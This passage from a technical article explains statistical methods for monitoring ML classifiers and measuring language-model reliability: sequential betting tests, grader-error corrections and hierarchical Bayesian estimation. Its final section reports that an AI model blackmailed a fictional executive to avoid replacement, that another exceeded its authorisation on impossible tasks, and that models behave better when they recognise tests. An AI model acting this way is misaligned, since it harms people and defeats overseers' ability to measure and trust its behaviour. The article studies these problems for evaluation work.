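2. For each input in this sample, the developer calculates twelve signals from the classifier's output, such as its confidence, the gap between its two highest logits, and the entropy of its probabilities. Logistic regression then learns to predict from these signals whether the classifier is right.
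3. The developer applies this formula to the test set and to the user's inputs. Each input receives a probability that the classifier is right, and the average over a set is its estimated accuracy.
4. A non-inferiority test compares the two averages. It starts from the hypothesis that the user's average is lower by more than a margin m. If the data reject this hypothesis, the filter returns "suitable", and otherwise "inconclusive".

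Let a_test and a_user be the two averages, s_test and s_user the standard deviations of the individual probabilities, and n_test and n_user the numbers of inputs. The test statistic is

t = (a_user − a_test + m) / √(s_test²/n_test + s_user²/n_user)

With large samples and a 5% significance level, the classifier counts as "suitable" if t exceeds about 1.64. Suppose the averages are 93% on 2,000 test inputs and 92% on 1,000 user inputs, both standard deviations are 0.15, and the margin m is 3 percentage points. Then t is 3.4, so the classifier passes. With a margin of 1.5 points, t would be 0.9 and the result inconclusive.

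The test limits the chance of a wrong "suitable" to 5% only if the estimated accuracies are unbiased or the developer knows their bias. Let δ_test and δ_user be the amounts by which the estimates exceed the true accuracies. The developer must then replace the margin m with

m′ = m + δ_test − δ_user

If the estimate is right on the test set but 2 points too high on the user's data, a margin of 3 points shrinks to 1 point, and t in the example drops to zero. If the bias on the user's data were 19 points, as in the DoC calculation for unseen subtypes, m′ would be −16 points, and the classifier could pass only if its estimated accuracy were at least 16 points higher on the user's data than on the test set.

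Measuring δ_user requires labels for the user's data. Pouget and colleagues state that the filter has no guarantee against wrong approvals unless the calibration error is known and small, and they suggest collecting a small labelled sample from time to time. But if accuracy is around 90%, measuring the bias with a standard error of one percentage point could take up to 900 labels, and with that many the operator could measure accuracy directly about as well.

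Pouget and colleagues tested the filter with m = 0 and without correcting the margin. On satellite images from later years, 92% of its decisions were right, and it wrongly returned "suitable" in 1.8% of the cases where accuracy had fallen. Combining tests on old and new years gave nearly 29,000 comparisons. In about 8,400 of them, accuracy was more than 3 percentage points lower on the user's data, and the filter returned "suitable" in none of these. This is good evidence for that dataset, but weaker than the same number of independent comparisons would provide, because all the comparisons came from three trained networks and 46 sets of user data. Pouget and colleagues limit the filter to covariate shift and average accuracy, and do not recommend it where individual failures are critical.

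### A betting test for labelled inputs

An operator who can label some inputs as they arrive does not have to assume anything about the model's confidence. The ordinary confidence bound requires the number of tests to be fixed in advance, so it is unsuitable for repeated checks as labels come in. A betting test allows the operator to check as often as they like.

The operator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on the model failing. Let zᵢ be 1 if the model fails on the i-th labelled input and 0 if it succeeds, let ε be the highest failure probability the operator will tolerate, and let λᵢ, between 0 and 1/ε, be the size of the bet. The operator must choose each bet before seeing the result. The wealth after t inputs is

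W_t = Π (1 + λᵢ(zᵢ − ε)), multiplied over i = 1, …, t

If the chance of failure, given all earlier results, is never above ε, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, and so does the wealth. Suppose the operator stops and raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, which happens with probability A. The expected wealth under this rule is at least A/α. It can't exceed 1, so A, the chance of ever raising a false alarm, is at most α, however long the model runs.

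If the failure probability has risen to q, the wealth grows fastest with

λ = (q − ε) / (ε(1 − ε))

Each failure then multiplies the wealth by q/ε, and each success multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − ε). The average growth in the logarithm of the wealth per input is

q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

Suppose the operator tolerates a failure probability of 1%, the true probability has risen to 3%, and α is 0.01. The best λ is about 2.02. Each failure then triples the wealth, and each success reduces it by 2%. The logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.0132 per input on average and has to reach ln(100), or about 4.6, which takes about 350 labelled inputs. The true average is closer to 380, because the last failure usually carries the wealth past 100.

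| Tolerated failure probability | Actual failure probability | Average labelled inputs before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 380 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1,240 |
| 0.01 | 0.0125 | 16,000 |
| 0.002 | 0.0094 | 720 |

The last row shows the road-sign classifier after the increase in snow. At one sign a minute, 720 signs take twelve hours of driving, if somebody labels every sign. Small increases in the error rate take far longer to detect, and are also hard to detect with a test of fixed size. A single test of 2,000 labelled inputs with a 5% chance of a false alarm would detect a rise from 1% to 1.25% only about a quarter of the time.

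The chance of failure on each input must stay within the tolerance regardless of earlier results, though the inputs do not have to be independent. The operator should therefore count several pictures of the same sign as one demand, because a cluster of failures on them could trigger a false alarm.

### Detection delay

These delays assume that the operator knows the new failure probability and starts the test when the shift occurs. In practice, the model may work well for a long time before the shift, and a fixed bet loses wealth throughout that period. Suppose the failure probability is 0.5% for the first 1,000 labelled inputs and then rises to 3%. With λ fixed at 2.02, the wealth falls to less than a millionth of its starting value by the shift, and an alarm takes about 1,500 further inputs instead of 380.

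Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, adjust the bet to past results. Let μ̂ be the average of the earlier losses and σ̂² their variance. Their bet is

λ = (μ̂ − ε) / (σ̂² + (μ̂ − ε)²)

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 1/(2ε). The operator therefore stops betting while the observed failure rate is below the tolerance, which preserves the wealth. Calculating the averages from recent inputs alone makes the test react faster, but Timans and colleagues warn that it can also cause more false alarms. The formula is an approximation and is cautious when failures are rare. For a rise from 1% to 3% it gives a λ of 0.68 instead of 2.02, even if μ̂ and σ̂² are exactly right, and the simple estimate of the delay goes from 350 inputs to about 520.

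Timans and colleagues tested the method on several gradual shifts, with a tolerance of 10% and a permitted false-alarm probability of 10%. In one, pictures of house numbers slowly replaced the kind of photographs a network was trained on, and the network had to flag them as unfamiliar. In another, a network trained on eleven years of satellite images had to name a set of likely land uses for images from the next five years. Comparing the average failure rate with the tolerance gave the quickest alarms but too many false ones. Among the tests that stayed within the false-alarm limit, the betting test had the shortest delays.

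The method needs the true label after every decision. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the detection delay by also using unlabelled inputs. At each step they had one labelled input and fifteen unlabelled ones. A second model labels all sixteen, and the true label corrects for that model's bias, much as in prediction-powered active testing. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average loss since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the loss before deployment by more than a tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the second model is, but a poor one reduces the delay only slightly.

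| Task | Average loss exceeds the tolerance | Alarm with labels alone | Alarm with added unlabelled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | step 600 | step 800 | step 760 |
| Answering questions that become harder | step 280 | step 530 | step 500 |

The unlabelled inputs shortened the delay by about 20% in the first task and 12% in the second, with a fairly loose limit of 25% on the chance of a false alarm. A method that used no labels raised no alarm on the noisy images during the test. For the questions, which a small language model answered, the alarm came earlier with a better second model, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and about step 509 with a small open model.

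Zhang and colleagues monitor the average loss since deployment, but this average can hide a recent change. If a model fails on 1% of its first 10,000 demands and on 3% of all later ones, its average failure rate takes another 10,000 demands to reach 2%. The betting test of Timans and colleagues is better suited to sudden shifts because it tests the current failure probability. The average is more useful to an operator who wants to ignore brief disturbances.

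### Which inputs receive labels

A monitor can only detect failures among labelled inputs. In the earlier example, the fleet labels road signs from a map, and few snowy signs receive labels. The failure rate among labelled signs after the increase in snow is therefore about 0.003 instead of 0.0094. With a tolerance of 0.002, the betting test would need about 19,000 labelled signs to raise an alarm, instead of 720. Labelling a small random sample by hand would take longer per sign but would detect the shift with far fewer labels.

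An overall failure rate can also hide a change in a small group, but checking every group separately takes many more labels. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many in *Available Guardrails*, for systems that accept only outputs judged reliable and pass the rest to a person. Suppose an operator wants to show that at most 10% of each group's accepted outputs are wrong, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying any group. If the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 labelled outputs for an 80% chance of success. With fifty groups, each needs 450 (22,500 in total), because each group adds another chance of wrongly certifying one. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. Combining groups reduces the number of labels needed, but a combined group can meet the target even when one of the original groups does not.

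## Measuring the reliability of language models

A language model has a failure probability p in the same sense as a classifier, but p is harder to measure. Conventional software fails when it departs from its specification, but a language model has no full specification, so the assessor must choose a criterion of failure for each kind of task, such as a set of tests for a program or an expert's judgement for a legal analysis. Tasks also vary widely, and a model that is good at one kind may be poor at another. People can't read thousands of long answers, so testers usually grade them with a program or a second language model, which makes its own mistakes. The same prompt may also produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

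### Answers that vary between runs

Even a model that always picks the most likely next word can give different results on different runs. *MemCode* (2026), a study of memory for AI agents, ran GPT-4o-mini this way six times on 1,540 questions, and the number of right answers varied by 13, or 0.84 percentage points. *MemCode* attributes this partly to the provider's servers and partly to borderline decisions by the automatic judge. The variation is smaller than the error from the choice of questions: an accuracy of 78% on 1,540 random questions has a standard error of 1.1 points.

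Let sᵢ be the probability that the model succeeds on task i. If a tester draws m random tasks and runs each one k times, the variance of the average success rate is

(1/m) [V + A/k]

where V is the variance of sᵢ between tasks and A is the average of sᵢ(1 − sᵢ). Extra runs reduce only the second term. Suppose a model always solves 60% of tasks, never solves 20%, and solves the other 20% half the time. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.6 points for one run and 4.1 points for ten. Using 200 tasks once each would bring it down to 3.2 points.

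Repeated runs are still needed to show how failures are spread across tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes two common measures: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. The table compares the model just described with one that has a 70% chance of success on every task.

| Result | 70% on every task | Mixed tasks |
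|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 70% | 70% |
| At least one of eight runs of the same task succeeds | 99.99% | 80% |
| All eight runs of the same task succeed | 6% | 60% |
| One run on each of eight random tasks, all successful | 6% | 6% |

The last row is the only one that gives reliability over many demands as defined for p, and it depends only on the average. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k for a task equals the kth power of its single-run success rate only if the runs are independent.

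Language models often solve some tasks much more reliably than others. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it must succeed on all eight runs. If every task had a 60% chance of success on each run, independent of the other runs, the second figure would be under 2%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to three attempts at each of 257 programming tasks. It solved 47.1% on the first attempt and 49.4% within three attempts. If attempts were independent and every task had the same chance of success, it would have solved 85% within three attempts, so most of the failures came from tasks that the model failed every time.

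How much the results vary also depends on the model. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents looked for the causes of software faults, with three passes per case. Replacing a weaker model with a stronger one raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in only some passes fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. With the weaker model, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% on its three passes, so a single-pass comparison could have ranked the agents wrongly.

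### Errors by automatic graders

Suppose a grader catches a share h of wrong answers and marks a share f of right answers as wrong. On average, it reports a failure rate of

p h + (1 − p) f

If p is 0.02, h is 0.9 and f is 0.03, the reported rate is 0.047, more than twice the true one, and grading more answers does not reduce this error. A tester who knows h and f can solve for p:

p = (reported rate − f) / (h − f)

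In practice the tester must estimate the grader's miss rate and its false alarm rate, f, by checking some of its decisions by hand. An estimate of f from 200 right answers has a standard error of 0.012, which alone gives the corrected failure rate, p, a standard error of about 0.014. When failures are rare, it is better to have people check every answer that the grader marks as wrong. This removes the false alarms, so the only remaining errors are the failures that the grader missed.

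*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating statistics directly from a language model's grades, which it describes as common practice. Its software, evalstats, corrects the model's grades using a sample that people have graded, as prediction-powered active testing does with a proxy labeller's labels.

A grader can also apply its criterion perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied agents on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects could not use as it was, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. A grader that only runs the code would count these answers as successes, even though they are failures for a user who needs finished code.

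### Sharing evidence between tasks

Testers can rarely afford a large test for every kind of task, and some agent tasks cost hundreds of dollars each to run. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) therefore use a hierarchical model, in which results on one kind of task also inform the estimates for related kinds. They designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues build on this idea in their HIP-LLM method.

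HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Suppose the model succeeds on C of N tasks in a subdomain. All subdomains in a domain share a beta prior with mean μ and strength ν. For given values of these, the posterior mean of the subdomain's success probability is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

The prior therefore counts as ν earlier tasks with a success rate of μ. With μ = 0.9 and ν = 50, a subdomain with 6 successes in 10 tasks gets an estimate of 0.85, while one with 600 successes in 1,000 gets 0.61. The assessor doesn't know μ and ν, so HIP-LLM gives each its own prior and updates both with the results from the whole domain. If the subdomains have similar results, ν tends to rise, and each subdomain's results affect the estimates for the others more.

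HIP-LLM then calculates an overall success probability by weighting each subdomain by its share of use within its domain, and each domain by its share of all use. It treats domains as independent, so results in coding don't affect the estimate for law. An assessor who thinks the two are related can make them subdomains of one larger domain.

The assessor gives a range for each parameter of the priors on μ and ν instead of choosing one prior. HIP-LLM calculates a posterior for many combinations of values in these ranges and reports the lowest and highest results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. The prior is a beta distribution whose two parameters can each lie anywhere from 1 to 3. The posterior mean of the probability of heads ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, which is too narrow. With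 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range would shrink to between 0.300 and 0.302.

Setting a separate range for each parameter can also allow priors that the assessor did not intend. To express a belief that average success in a domain is between 0.8 and 0.9, the paper lets the parameters of the beta prior on μ vary from 8 to 18 and from 2 to 4, but parameters of 8 and 4 give a mean of 0.67. The ranges are also restrictive, because they include only beta and gamma priors. Conservative Bayesian inference allows priors of any shape, so its worst case can be much worse than the lower end of HIP-LLM's range.

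HiBayES describes success by its log odds:

ln(θ / (1 − θ)) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + β_kX_k

Here θ is the success probability and the Xs are features of the test, such as the domain or how much reasoning the model is allowed to do. HiBayES produces a single posterior and assumes that the test data represent how the model will be used. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list explicit usage weights, informative priors and predictions over several tasks as advantages of HIP-LLM. But HiBayES users can also choose informative priors and could weight the results by use, so the difference is smaller than this list suggests.

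There is some evidence that hierarchical models improve on simpler statistics. In *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, methods that ignored the grouping of tasks gave biased estimates. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates made by resampling whole clusters. NIST, the American standards agency, found that a related kind of model gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and estimated their uncertainty more efficiently, but it required more assumptions. When the groups are unknown, testers can look for them in the prompts. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, cluster similar prompts before fitting a hierarchical model, and report errors 4% to 73% smaller on tests of resistance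 to attack.

### Several tasks in a row

Users often need a model to complete several tasks without a failure. Suppose it succeeds on 95 of 100 independent tasks. The plain estimate of its chance of succeeding on the next ten is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the success probability θ is a beta distribution with parameters 96 and 6, and the expected value of θⁿ is the product

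Π (96 + j) / (96 + n + j), over j = 0, 1, …, 5

For n = 10 this is 0.56. It is lower than 0.60 because the uniform prior counts as one earlier success and one earlier failure, which reduces the mean of θ from 0.95 to 96/102, or 0.941. The tenth power of that mean is 0.545. Uncertainty about θ raises the result to 0.56, because values of θ above the mean raise the average of θ¹⁰ more than equally distant values below the mean reduce it.

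| Tasks in a row | Plain estimate | Posterior mean of θ, raised to the power n | Expected chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.545 | 0.560 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.015 |

For long runs, the expected chance is higher than the plain estimate, but uncertainty still reduces what the assessor can safely promise. There is a 5% probability that θ is below about 0.90, in which case the chance of ten successes is below 0.34.

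### Experiments with HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues demonstrated HIP-LLM on four models from 2024 and 2025. They had no data on real use, so they weighted the benchmarks roughly by size. The first four rows of the table give the accuracies they report. The last row is recalculated from these accuracies using the paper's weights.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
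|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (basic Python) | 0.440 | 0.471 | 0.450 | 0.447 |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 0.490 | 0.420 | 0.493 | 0.483 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.883 |
| RACE-H (school reading tests) | 0.820 | 0.552 | 0.840 | 0.859 |
| Weighted average | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

These numbers conflict with the paper's text. On RACE-H, Haiku has the highest accuracy and GPT-4o by far the lowest, but the text describing the posteriors ranks Haiku last and GPT-4o second. The text also ranks GPT-4o second overall, with all four models above about 0.80. The priors carried as much weight as at most about 25 tasks on average, too few to reverse results from thousands of questions. Either the accuracies or the posteriors must be wrong, so the experiments illustrate the method but do not establish a ranking.

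If the accuracies are right, the usage weights can matter a lot. As the share of RACE-H in the reading tasks rises from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's success rate on them falls from 0.87 to 0.59, while Sonnet's falls only from 0.89 to 0.85. The prior mattered less than the weights. Changing the parameters of the prior on μ moved the posterior up or down, while changing those of the prior on ν mainly made it wider or narrower.

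In a simulation with a known success probability of 0.586, HIP-LLM was not clearly more accurate than simpler methods. With 1,900 tasks and the correct usage weights, its posterior medians ranged from 0.574 to 0.582. HiBayES gave 0.575, and a separate uniform prior for each subdomain gave 0.578. Two of HIP-LLM's three printed results for 19,000 tasks contain an error, because their ranges of medians lie entirely outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible.

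To study memory, the researchers asked 299 BoolQ questions in one session and kept the whole conversation, which grew to about 200 kilobytes. They raised the assumed BoolQ success rate from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945 to represent the effect of memory, and the overall estimate rose smoothly. This shows how the estimate depends on the success rate, but it doesn't test dependence between tasks. If an early mistake in a conversation made later mistakes more likely, the average success rate could stay the same while the effective number of tests fell, as happens with road-sign pictures from the same drive.

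### Agents and the mix of tasks

An agent's failure probability can depend even more on what people ask it to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's coding agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. At these rates, a team whose tasks were 90% monitoring and 10% writing serving code would see a success rate of 74%, and a team with the opposite mix would see 30%. If the tasks were independent, the first team would have a 22% chance of five successes in a row and the second a 0.3% chance.

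The overall 46% success rate is therefore specific to OpenAI's mix of tasks. That mix can change as the agents improve, because researchers who see them succeed may give them harder work. The overall rate could then stay flat even while the agents get better at every kind of task.

The steps within an agent's task are not independent, so multiplying their success rates can give the wrong success rate for the task. Fifty independent steps with a 99% success rate would all succeed 61% of the time. A real agent might notice and correct an error, or base later steps on it. Counting the whole task as one demand avoids the problem, unless the agent carries memory from task to task. In that case, the demand has to be the whole period between resets, which leaves far fewer tests. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest modelling such dependence with hidden states that change during an interaction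 and affect the chance of failure, but HIP-LLM does not do this yet.

An agent whose steps vary between runs may be more likely to produce wrong results. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks and compared which tools they used and in what order. Where the sequence of tools was consistent, 90.2% of the results were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was not. Differences in the inputs that agents gave the tools had no significant relation to success. Consistency can be measured without knowing the right answers, but easy tasks probably produce both consistent steps and correct results, and an agent can also make the same mistake every time. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, concludes that a single run shows whether an agent was right but not whether it is consistent.

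### Models that recognise tests

Test results can also mislead when the model has already seen the questions. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI explains that it stopped reporting results on this set of programming problems because scores increasingly reflected how much of the set the models had seen in training.

A model may also recognise an unfamiliar test as a test. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. Passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reported more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra.

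Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters if recognition changes its behaviour, and there is evidence that it can. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The experiments did not assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

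Let f_T be the failure probability when the model recognises a test, f_U the failure probability when it does not, and r the share of tests it recognises. The test then measures

r f_T + (1 − r) f_U

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, the true p is f_U. Suppose f_T is 0.001, f_U is 0.02 and r is 0.8. The measured failure rate is then about 0.005, a quarter of the true p. Increasing the number of tests of the same kind from 3,000 to 300,000 reduces the standard error from 0.0013 to 0.00013, but the average result stays at about 0.005, so the tester becomes more confident in an estimate that is too low.

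The tester could estimate f_U from the unrecognised tests alone, but would have to know which tests those are. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it is being tested, but it can also recognise a test without writing this down. The unrecognised tests may also differ from ordinary use in other ways, for instance by being simpler.

A result of zero failures needs the same caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If the test had 300 independent cases, the 95% upper bound on GPT-6 Astra's failure rate would be 1%, but only for cases like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that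 readers should consider it together with the evidence that the model recognises evaluations.

Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by building the test from records of real tasks, with the original files and instructions. They can also grade a random sample of the model's work in use, where there is no test to recognise. This gives direct evidence about f_U, but only after deployment, when any failures have real consequences.
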